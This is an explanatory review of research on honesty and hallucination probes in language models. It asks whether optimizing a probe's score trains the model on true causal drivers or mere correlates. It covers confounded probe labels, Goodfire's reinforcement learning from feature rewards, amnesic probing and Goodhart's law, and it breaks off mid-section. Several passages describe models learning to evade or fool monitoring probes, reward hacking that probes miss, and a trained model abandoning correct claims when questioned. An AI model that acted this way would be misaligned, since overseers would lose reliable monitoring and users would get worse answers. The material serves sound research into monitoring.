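# Optimizing correlates versus causal drivers of honesty and harmlessness in language models

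## What a probe reads and what drives behavior

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, then revises that list layer by layer to predict the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict a labeled property, such as whether the model is lying. Most people interested in probes want to use them to monitor models. But a probe also scores each response, so a developer who wants a more honest model could train the model to improve that score.

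The effect of training on a probe's score would depend on whether the probe detects a causal driver of honesty or a correlate. A causal driver is an internal variable that, when changed with everything else held fixed, changes whether the model behaves honestly. A correlate varies with honesty in the data without producing it. A probe can perform very well by detecting either one.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested a probe intended to measure honesty on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The probe uses a method from Zou and colleagues called representation engineering. They first compared true answers from the ordinary assistant with false ones the model gave while playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probe ranked the true answer higher in about 92% of random pairs. Then they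 gave the model sums with a formatting instruction, such as 7+6 with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. Here the probe ranked the true answer higher in only about 7% of pairs. A developer who trained a model on this score could well end up with one that follows formatting instructions but gets sums wrong.

### How labels decide what a probe measures

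A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. Scaled to length one, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Researchers often speak of "the honesty direction", as though w stood for the concept. That is a hypothesis about w, and fitting the probe does not test it.

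The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0, like the 0.069 behind the "7 pairs out of 100" above, means the probe separates the two classes well but ranks them in the wrong order, so reversing the sign of w makes it a good detector on that data.

The simplest way to choose w is to subtract the average activation of the dishonest examples from that of the honest ones, which gives the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare it with the Fisher discriminant, which corrects the mean difference for how widely the examples scatter within each class. The correction helps detection but can put a large weight on an entry of h that has nothing to do with honesty. Suppose one entry carries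 honesty plus some noise, and another carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so it gives the second a large weight. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, analyzed the same effect in brain recordings, where a feature can help decode a stimulus without being an effect of it.

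What a probe reads depends mostly on how its training examples are labeled, whichever formula is used. Training finds a w that separates the examples marked honest from those marked dishonest, and it can use any difference between the two groups. The data behind the Zou probe consist of true scientific statements, each placed once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be untruthful. Because every statement is true, truth cannot separate the groups. They differ in the instruction and in whether the statement obeys it, since a true statement complies with "be honest" and violates "be untruthful". The failure on the sums is therefore not very surprising.

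*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small game in which a model sees a secret bit and should report it to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. A truth probe fitted only on ally conversations is identical to a probe for the prescribed answer, because the two labels match on every example. On rival conversations the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to produce a version of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, that deceived the rival on every test trial. Ally-only probes scored 0.006 for truth at its final layer. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second set of probes also had about twice as many examples,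 and the prompt states the bit outright, so the result establishes little more than that the truth was still readable.

Ordinary deception datasets have a milder form of this defect. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models whose system prompts asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. In 29 to 41 percent of the examples labeled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer anyway, so it may not have deceived at all. The probe on the 27-billion-parameter model did almost equally well on both kinds of example, with an AUROC of 1.000 when the answer was false and 0.998 when it was correct. The probe had detected the prompt, or possibly an intention to deceive that the prompt induced. Kumar thinks the prompt is more likely.

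Better training data improves probes. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on a mixture that included questions whose system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so the true answer differed from the obedient one. The probe scored 1.000 on the sums, and 0.976 when true and false answers both followed the same persona prompt. They had designed the training data with these tests in mind, so the 0.976 is the more impressive result. On Gemma 4, however, a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" passed all three of their tests for known confounders almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the shared persona prompts, presumably because of confounders that nobody has identified yet.

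### Truth, honesty, harmlessness and tone

Some of the confusion comes from labels that don't separate truth from honesty. A statement is true if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker represents as true, so an honest model can be wrong, and a model that means to lie can say something true by accident. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model a factual question several times in a neutral way to get a belief B, then put it in a situation where it has a reason to mislead to get a statement S. The model lied if S differs from B, and it was inaccurate if B differs from the facts, regardless of S.

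Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so a benchmark that rewards correct answers was no substitute for a measure of honesty in these models. They date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may differ.

All this assumes that a model has something like beliefs and that researchers can find out what they are. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition where researchers lack insight into what a model assesses to be true. Role-play adds a further difficulty, since a model playing a flat-earther might represent a flat earth as true for that character. Von Klinski and colleagues stipulate that a lie is a statement that contradicts what the default assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They chose this definition because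 the user reads the same falsehood whichever character the model is playing. Researchers who use a different definition will want different labels and will get a different probe.

Harmlessness means not helping with harm, and it neither requires honesty nor follows from it. A model can refuse to explain how to make a poison and lie about why it refuses, or it can explain the recipe candidly. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) says that one deception probe measures whether the model believes it is being honest, which leaves open whether the model's behavior is helpful. Such a probe would detect nothing in a system that did damage while sincerely believing it was right.

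A probe may also pick up the wording that tends to accompany honesty, refusal or lying. Sincere people often hedge, refusals often include apologies, and the lies in training sets often come from villains or press officers. If a probe's honest examples mostly contained phrases like "I may be wrong, but" and its dishonest examples were brash, it could give a high honesty score to any hedged reply, including one that contradicts what the model represents as true. Text-based research offers little protection against this error because, according to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), work on hedging has not distinguished performed hesitancy from genuine expressions of uncertainty.

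There is direct evidence that deception probes respond to other surface cues. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran two deception probes published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on sarcasm, games with the rule "wrong answers only", and requests to recite or translate someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged these examples as deceptive, although none of them involved deceiving anyone. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports similar false alarms on innocuous fiction. Careful test design can remove such cues, at least in part. *Telling FIBS* (2026) starts from multiple-choice questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten, then uses a hint to make it switch. The transcript alone does not reveal which answer the model believes, so a probe that succeeds on this test must be using something besides the visible text.

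### Three causal arrangements with the same accuracy

Even if a probe holds up through all of this, and its score correlates with honest behavior on every dataset anyone has thought to try, the signal it picks up could be related to that behavior in three different ways.

The signal a probe reads may drive the behavior. In that case, part of the model marks a claim as false, later layers use that mark to choose what to say, and changing the mark would change the answer. Or the signal may be a downstream trace that only records an answer something else determined. This is possible with probes that read the last token of a finished response, because any lie has already been written by then. Or the signal and the behavior may have a common cause. For example, a system prompt that instructs the model to lie may change the probed activation and, by a separate route, change the answer.

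A toy calculation shows why a probe's accuracy cannot distinguish a signal that drives behavior from one that only correlates with it. Suppose the signal and the behavior are each on half the time and off otherwise.

- If the signal drives the behavior, toss a coin for the signal and let the behavior copy it 90 percent of the time.
- If the signal is a trace, toss the coin for the behavior and let the signal copy that 90 percent of the time.
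- If there is a common cause, toss a hidden coin and let signal and behavior each copy it, independently, about 94.7 percent of the time. They then agree with probability 0.947² + 0.053², which is again 0.90.

All three recipes produce the same data, with both on in 45 percent of cases, both off in 45 percent, and a mismatch in the remaining 10 percent. Any probe will therefore have the same accuracy and AUROC under all three. The recipes differ only in what happens when someone sets the signal by hand.

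| Arrangement | Probe accuracy | Behavior on, after forcing the signal on | Behavior on, after forcing the signal off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal drives behavior | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Signal is a trace of behavior | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Common cause | 90% | 50% | 50% |

To tell a trace from a common cause, one would have to force the behavior and see whether the signal follows.

Weichwald and colleagues define one variable as a cause of another if setting the first from outside changes the distribution of the second. In their brain recordings, activity that precedes a movement cannot be an effect of it, but they still call a predictive feature only a potential cause, because a hidden common cause might produce both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, applies the same caution to language models. Decodability shows what a classifier can extract,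 but later layers may never use the decoded property, and a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

The gap also appears in real models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke activations of Gemma-2-9B into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many simpler parts. They then removed features while the model judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. Up to 27 percent of answers flipped when they removed features that a truth probe weighted heavily and that the model's answer was also sensitive to. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. When the researchers chose features on one half of the data and measured the effect on the other, the gap narrowed to about 12 percent against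 8.5. The ordering held, but the size of the effect is less certain than the 27 percent figure alone would indicate.

### From reading a score to optimizing it

Researchers commonly intervene on a model's internals in three ways. One is steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Sadeghi and Becker replace the activation h with h + a‖h‖w, where w is a unit vector and a sets the strength. If this shifts the output more than a random direction with a comparable side effect does, the model's behavior is sensitive to movement along w.

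Ablation removes a direction or a feature from the activations while the model runs. For a direction w of length one, this means replacing the activation vector h with h − (w·h)w. If the behavior depends on that component, removing it should change the behavior.

An interchange intervention replaces part of a model's activation on one input with the same part of its activation on another input. If the answer changes to fit the other input, that part carried information that the model uses.

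A direction that detects a concept well can do poorly in these tests. Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, they found that the directions that worked better for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. This can happen to a probe score when developers optimize it, which means training a model, or selecting among models or answers, to make w·h + b higher. The gradient of the score with respect to the activation is w. Training on the score therefore favors whatever moves activations along w, and this gradient is the same whether the movement comes from telling the truth, hedging more or following formatting instructions. The more optimization pressure a developer applies,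 the more chances there are for the score to rise through changes that are easier to make than becoming more truthful. The probe's earlier AUROC can't rule this out, because it describes the model before training changed it.

There are three main views on what to do about this. One is to train on the probe's reading, taking care over how the probe is combined with the training. Another is to use the reading for monitoring but not trust it as a training target. The third is to train only on internal variables that intervention experiments have shown to drive the behavior.

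## The case for training a model on a probe's reading

Developers mostly train language models by rewarding outputs. A human rater, or a model that imitates one, scores a response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. But a dishonest process can produce the same response as an honest one and receive the same score. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a LessWrong post, argues that a capable enough model could learn to produce high-scoring outputs whatever its motives. A probe offers a second source of evidence. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) argues that developers can use one to reward a good internal process as well as a good output. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives examples of what developers might want to base rewards on: whether a model acted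 for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

The view also depends on models already representing the relevant concepts, and there is decent evidence that they do. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, write 256 candidate repairs for each factual error they had caught in its answers. The selected repair resolved about 22 percent of the errors when Gemma graded the candidates itself on a scale of 1 to 10, and about 34 percent when probes on Gemma's activations graded them. The activations evidently held information about repair quality that was missing from Gemma's written grades.

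Prasad and colleagues also argue from simplicity. The usual reward model is itself a large language model, and it can fit many different rules to the same limited data, including wrong ones. A small probe on existing features can fit far fewer. The comparison is true, but simplicity offers less protection than it might seem to. The Zou probe still learned the wrong rule from its labels, even though a linear probe is about as simple as a probe can be.

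Nanda responds to the general worry about Goodhart's law by arguing that all training optimizes some proxy for what developers want. He sees no fundamental reason to allow this for a model's outputs but forbid it for its internals. How badly each proxy fails when optimized is an empirical question.

In 2024 Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to detect sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. They subtracted a penalty based on the probe from the reward, and optimizing the adjusted reward made several open models less sycophantic. The probe did not read the activations of the models they wanted to improve, and the same is true of the most developed experiment for this view.

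### How Features as Rewards works

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). It aims to reduce hallucination, which here means stating a specific claim that a web search does not support.

The researchers began with Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemma answered each question four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, then extracted about 5 million checkable claims from the answers and looked them up on the web. It checked each claim twice, and the researchers kept a label only if both checks agreed. About 65 percent of the claims were labeled supported and 23 percent unsupported, and there was too little information to judge the rest.

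The researchers trained four probes on Gemma's activations to imitate these labels much more cheaply:

- The localization probe finds the stretches of text that contain a checkable claim.
- The classification probe estimates whether such a claim is a hallucination. Its AUROC on held-out data was 0.94.
- The correction probe estimates whether a proposed correction fixes the error without adding a new one.
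- The retraction probe estimates whether a proposed retraction withdraws the right claim.

These probes are all more complex than the linear probe of the previous section. The localization probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the others use attention to combine activations from many tokens. They are simple only compared with a 12-billion-parameter reward model.

During training, the model that is learning (the student) answers a question. When the classification probe gives a claim at least a 0.7 chance of being a hallucination, the student gets a fresh prompt that asks it to maintain, correct or retract the claim and to write a short continuation that does so. It makes 32 attempts per claim, and training favors those that earn more than the average of their group. In outline,

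reward = legibility × substance × probe score

where the probe score comes from the correction probe or the retraction probe, depending on what the student chose to do. Another copy of Gemma reads the text and judges legibility and substance. Its verdicts work as gates: an illegible attempt earns −0.2, and an attempt too vague to say what was wrong earns 0. If an attempt passes, the probe score decides its reward. The published rules give no positive reward for standing by the original claim.

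Retracting is much easier than correcting. Before training, 69 percent of Gemma's retractions of unsupported claims were good ones, against 15 percent of its corrections. The researchers therefore discounted retractions. They subtracted a penalty λ from the retraction probe's score and multiplied the result by 0.65, and after each step they updated the penalty:

λ(new) = λ(old) + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

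The penalty grows as long as retractions make up more than 40 percent of valid attempts. With λ at 0.1, a retraction that scores 0.8 earns 0.65 × 0.7, or about 0.46, while a correction with the same score can earn the full 0.8.

In the training runs, the student first learned to retract errors, which was easier than fixing them, and it took a second, hand-designed pressure to shift it toward fixing them. After 60 of the 360 steps, it correctly retracted about half of the errors that the monitoring probes had caught but fixed fewer than 3 percent, compared with 4 percent for the untrained model. By the end, it retracted 36 percent and fixed about 17 percent.

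### Why a frozen copy does the reading

During training, the student writes a repair, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text, and the reward probes read the copy's activations, never the student's. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own account of the work, explains that this setup is meant to teach the student to write text that scores well rather than to produce activations that fool the probe.

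The mathematics is simple. If developers compute gradients through a linear probe, training can raise the score by shifting the student's activations along w and leaving the behavior alone. In RLFR the reward r(y) depends only on the text y. Training follows the average of

(r(y) − baseline) × ∇ log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the student writes y. No term in this expression rewards the student for moving its own activations along w. Its activations will change, because its weights change, but they affect the reward only through the words they lead to.

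The student can't alter the frozen copy or its probe, but it can still find text that they score too highly. For example, a confident tone and a precise-looking date might make a wrong correction resemble a right one in the frozen copy's activations. The frozen copy and its probe together are a kind of reward model, and reward models have a long record of being gamed. A commenter on Nanda's post also notes that a reward model with a linear output is basically a probe on the last layer.

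The separation also has a drawback for honesty. Wehner and Fritz want probes in training because probes can reward good internal processes, but a frozen copy that reads finished text has no access to the process that produced it. This matters little for hallucination, since the copy has nearly the same factual knowledge as the student and can assess a claim about as well. It would matter more for lying. If the student came to represent a claim as false and asserted it anyway, the copy would receive only the assertion and might not represent the claim as false.

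### What the 58 percent consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that their trained model, running with its monitoring probes, produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model on 999 held-out questions. When the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 candidate repairs, and a majority vote decides whether to correct or retract the claim. The highest-scoring candidate of the chosen type then goes into the answer, and the model continues writing from there.

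| Setup | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | none |
| Trained model, writing unaided | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| Same, after counting which claims the repairs resolved | 7.4 | 58% |

Only the first 10 points reflect a change in what the model writes by itself. Another 35 come from inserting repairs into the answer, which seems to make the rest of the answer more careful and stops later claims from building on an early mistake. The last 13 come from errors that the repairs fixed, minus correct claims that the repairs damaged.

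Much of the effect of inserting repairs doesn't depend on the training. Goodfire reports that the repairs account for 24.9 points in the untrained Gemma, whose total reduction in hallucination with the same monitoring is about 31 percent. Training accounts for most of the remaining 27 points of the 58 percent reduction, and choosing among 32 candidates accounts for a small part. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labeled repairs reached a 39 percent reduction in a single run and did not improve the model's unaided writing. The probe reward therefore taught the model something that imitating the same data did not, but a headline of "58 percent less hallucination" greatly overstates how much the model changed.

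The approach is also cheap, which is probably its main practical attraction. The researchers estimate that the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check the same attempts with web searches would have cost at least $344,000. An earlier version of the project used Gemma's own written grades as the reward, which would also have been cheap, but the resulting model hallucinated more than before.

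### Checks on over-optimization, and a missing causal test

Prasad and colleagues used several independent measures to check whether the trained model had learned to score well on the probes without becoming more accurate. Gemini, with web access, graded the final answers, so the 58 percent figure doesn't depend on the probes' own scores. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not cut its errors by saying less. Gemini rated the trained model's answers better 50.9 percent of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little, and the largest drop was two points, on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

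The probes also still worked on the student's own activations. The reward probes selected equally good repairs whether they read the student or the frozen copy, and the monitoring probes caught about 62 percent of hallucinations before training and 61 percent after. This is good evidence that training had not hidden the relevant information from these probes. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a student has a direct incentive to hide that information, because using the frozen copy during training removed the incentive.

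These checks have gaps. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, using the same prompts and tools, so a systematic error by Gemini would inflate the result undetected. The researchers spot-checked over 500 examples by hand to limit this risk. They also say the student might learn to evade the probe under further optimization, and 360 steps are too few to rule that out.

Training had a side effect on how the model handles correct claims that the monitoring probes flag. The untrained Gemma stood by such claims between 29 and 44 percent of the time, but the trained student almost never did. The reward explains this well enough, since standing by a claim received no reward and well over 80 percent of flagged claims were wrong. The 58 percent figure already counts these mistakes against the model, at roughly one per answer. But the student has learned to back down whenever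 someone questions a claim, whether or not the claim is wrong. In one of the published examples, it disowned *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known US Supreme Court case, because it had invented some details about it. In about 3 percent of answers, repairs of this kind derailed the rest of the text.

Prasad and colleagues report no causal test of the features the reward probes read, such as steering along them, ablating them, or swapping them between inputs. They show which words the probes attend to, mostly names and the relations between them, and how activations cluster around a repair, but both analyses are descriptive. They acknowledge in their background section that a causal test would support a stronger claim about a probe.

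Supporters of this view can reply that a reward only needs to track the truth on the text the student writes. One of Goodfire's guesses about why the method works is that Gemma's mechanism for checking a fact may be poorly "wired up" to its output, so that the model represents doubt about a claim but states it anyway. Nobody has tested this guess, but if it is right, the probe reads a correlate that does little to drive Gemma's behavior, and training on it helped anyway. A signal could then be a useful training target without being a causal driver.

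The labels came from web searches, so the result is about factual accuracy rather than honesty, as the MASK benchmark defines those terms. Applying the method to honesty would require labels based on what the model believes, which are much harder to get.

### Conditions for using a probe in training

Few defenders of this view think that every use of a probe in training is safe. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts that optimizing against a detector partly selects for bad behavior that is harder to detect, but argues that the ratio of better behavior to worse detection varies enormously with the method.

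The post's main example is reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in a task to score well without doing the task as intended. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task, an accurate probe flags 16 as hacks, and training reinforces the other 16. Nearly all of the reinforced attempts passed because the model did not hack, and only a few because the probe missed a hack. Reinforcement learning amplifies differences that already exist among the attempts, so it should mostly strengthen the tendency not to hack.

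Suppose half of all attempts are hacks and the probe misses 5 percent of them. Honest attempts then make up 50 percent of the total and undetected hacks 2.5 percent. If training eliminates everything the probe flags and scales up the rest equally, hacking falls from 50 percent to about 4.8 percent, all of it undetectable by that probe. That would be a very good result, but hacks usually exist because they earn more reward on the task itself. If undetected hacks earn even slightly more than honest attempts, continued training will keep increasing their share. The argument is therefore sound for the start of training, which is where the post applies it, but gets weaker as training goes on. According to the post, it would also probably fail against a superintelligent model that was reasoning about how to subvert the probe.

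In the comments, the post's author ranks four ways of using the signal, from worst to best:

1. Compute gradients through the probe, which lets training rotate the probed representation slightly and leave the behavior intact.
2. Use the probe's score on the model's own activations as a reinforcement learning reward.
3. Do the same with a frozen copy as the reader, as in RLFR.
4. Separate the part of the system that holds beliefs from the part that learns what to value, and never let the reward update the beliefs directly.

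The author credits the last idea to Steven Byrnes and expects it to be quite hard to apply to language models, which have no such division. Goodfire agrees about the worst option, conceding in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that naive training through a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. Its guiding principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent, because if the data push a model toward a concept, blocking one direction for it will eventually fail when the model learns another way to represent it.

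Nanda adds that refitting the probe every hundred steps or so worries him more than keeping its weights fixed throughout training. Refitting probably makes the training more effective, since it adjusts the probe to changes in the model. But while a new probe may still be able to read a model that has evaded one fixed probe, a model that has evaded a long series of refitted probes may have stopped representing the concept in any form that a probe can read.

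A probe's signal should also be harder to disguise when it captures a feature the model needs for its task, because hiding that feature would make the model worse at the task. If a model can disguise a feature without harming its own reasoning, even modest training pressure may be enough to make it do so. A single direction for reward hacking, a behavior that probably involves many parts of the network, looks easy to disguise. Nanda argues that an intervention has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well in training. If the model has an acceptable alternative, the intervention only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to learn. Hallucination may be a favorable case, since a model can always admit that it is unsure.

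Developers who train on a probe's reading also need a way to check the finished model. Goodfire proposes to train with one set of interpretability techniques and test with another. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a later LessWrong post, similarly argues that the real danger is training against every reliable monitoring method until none remains. Both positions assume that the other techniques still work after training makes one unreliable. Nanda says he doesn't know whether this is true. He also doesn't know whether a new probe would work after training against a fixed one, or how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it.

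## The case that a probe's reading is an unsafe target

The second view is that probes are acceptable as monitors but not as training targets. Its supporters argue that a model may not use the information a probe can read, and that training raises a score in whatever way is easiest. If both points hold, a developer who trains on a probe may improve the score without changing the model's behavior. Much of the evidence that models don't always use the information probes extract comes from older research on grammar, where correct labels are much easier to get than for honesty.

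### Control tasks

A probe has parameters of its own, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this using part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word of a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tag 17. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

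They ran the test on activations from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags right and 71.2 percent of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network is slightly more accurate, but it can memorize almost anything about individual words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

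Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a new kind of probe that learned random tags with 74 percent accuracy. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, which contradicted the paper's other results, and the paper questions whether accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. This limitation matters for honesty probes because honesty is a property of statements.

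*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea. It trains probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a chain of reasoning lets the model recover the answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe might do well just by recognizing a state's position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' average AUROC was 0.26 to 0.28 higher than the control probes'.

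Control tasks can expose a probe that memorizes, but they miss the error that matters most when choosing a training target, which is that the probe has learned the wrong property. A probe that tracks obedience to an instruction, as the Zou probe seems to, would still do badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. Control tasks also don't test whether the model uses the property the probe has learned.

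### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly, by ablation. They chose BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words, and six linguistic properties that probes can detect in its final layer. For each property, they did the following:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove from the activations every direction that the probe relies on.
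3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's output layer and count how many words it still predicts correctly.

Any large change to the activations might do damage, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. The table gives four of the six properties, in percent.

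| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT evidently used parts of speech. A probe could also find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that removal caused, although six data points can't establish much.

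The phrase result also depends on the task. In this experiment, BERT scored 94 percent because it could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT's accuracy was 57.7 percent. It fell by 0.8 points when they removed information about phrase starts and by 1.5 points when they removed information about phrase ends. Removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when the word is hidden.

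The removal method was also crude. To erase grammatical relations between words, it removed 738 directions from activations with only 768 entries. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7 percent, but removing random directions also lowered it to 12 percent. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on three of the properties. For two of them, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so the original method could not show that BERT used either one. They then tried a gentler method that removes one direction per class, computed from class averages. Erasing grammatical relations this way reduced accuracy from 94.1 to 79.5 percent, while removing as many random directions left it at 94.0. So BERT does use grammatical relations, but much less than the original drop to 7 percent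 would suggest. They had no data for phrase boundaries and could not recheck that result, but it is less exposed to the problem because removing a phrase boundary took at most 36 directions.

Probes are also poor at finding where a model uses a property. They recovered parts of speech with over 80 percent accuracy from every layer of BERT, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11 when the word was visible. *LEACE* (2023), with a more precise removal method, also found the effect concentrated there. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of a more recent model, Chameleon-7B, so a developer could not have used accuracy to identify layer 5, where interventions had their largest effect.

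Belinkov traces the problem to the way researchers build probes. They train the model first, then train the probe on its stored activations, without involving the model's original task. Ravichander and colleagues, whom he cites, trained models on data in which a property never varied and was therefore useless for the task, yet probes could still recover it.

Belinkov's review also includes evidence that probes can detect information a model uses. Giulianelli and colleagues shifted a language model's activations along a probe's gradient, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. Lovering and colleagues found that models tended to rely on the features that were easiest to extract. Belinkov concludes that probes can show how extractable a property is, but that showing the model uses it requires an intervention. None of this shows that probes usually detect properties the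 model doesn't use.

Similarly, a probe that is right when the model is wrong does not prove that the model failed to use the information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on trials where a model had given a wrong answer, and the probe recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing. The paper presents this as support for the hypothesis that the information was present but not used. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample to the general inference. A model could always answer A but give B a higher internal score when B is correct than when it is wrong. A probe could then be right on every one of the model's errors, even though the information did reach the model's output scores, because B's score never rose above A's.

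### Scores that move without the behavior

A probe that does detect the right property may detect something else along with it. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple proof that accuracy can't reveal this. Let T be the target and N a nuisance, each either 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.5N

The score s₂ is at least 1 when T is 1 and at most 0.5 when T is 0, so both scores rank every positive example above every negative one and have a perfect AUROC. But anyone who can switch N from 0 to 1 can raise s₂ by 0.5 without changing T.

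Klein found the same thing in real probes. He trained them to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, using data in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90 percent of the time. He then tested them on reviews in which human writers had changed only the opinion of the food. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, nine probes had statistically equivalent accuracy, but the edits shifted their service scores by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between their scores for good and bad service. Across four such tasks, the more accurate probes were sometimes more sensitive to the irrelevant attribute and sometimes less. Training on balanced data removed most of the systematic effect, so the main cause was the correlation in the training set.

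Klein edited text and measured how the probe's reading changed, but did not test what the model does with the information. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by ablating features. Removing the features that only the truth probe weighted heavily changed few answers, but it shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the features that the probe shared with the model. A large shift is expected, because they chose the probe-only features for their alignment with the probe. Still, within one model, the removals that shifted the reading most were not the ones that changed the most answers.

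### Four varieties of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, the cases with the highest measure tend to have both a high goal value and a positive error, so their goal value will tend to be lower than the measure suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The players will be good on average, but not as good as their height would predict if height alone determined ability. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variety of Goodhart to beat, since Bayes' rule can discount the estimate for noise. A probe fitted by least squares already applies such a discount.

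Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases unlike any in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. A linear probe has no such built-in limit, so its score keeps rising for as long as training can push activations along its weight vector w, even far beyond anything in the probe's training data.

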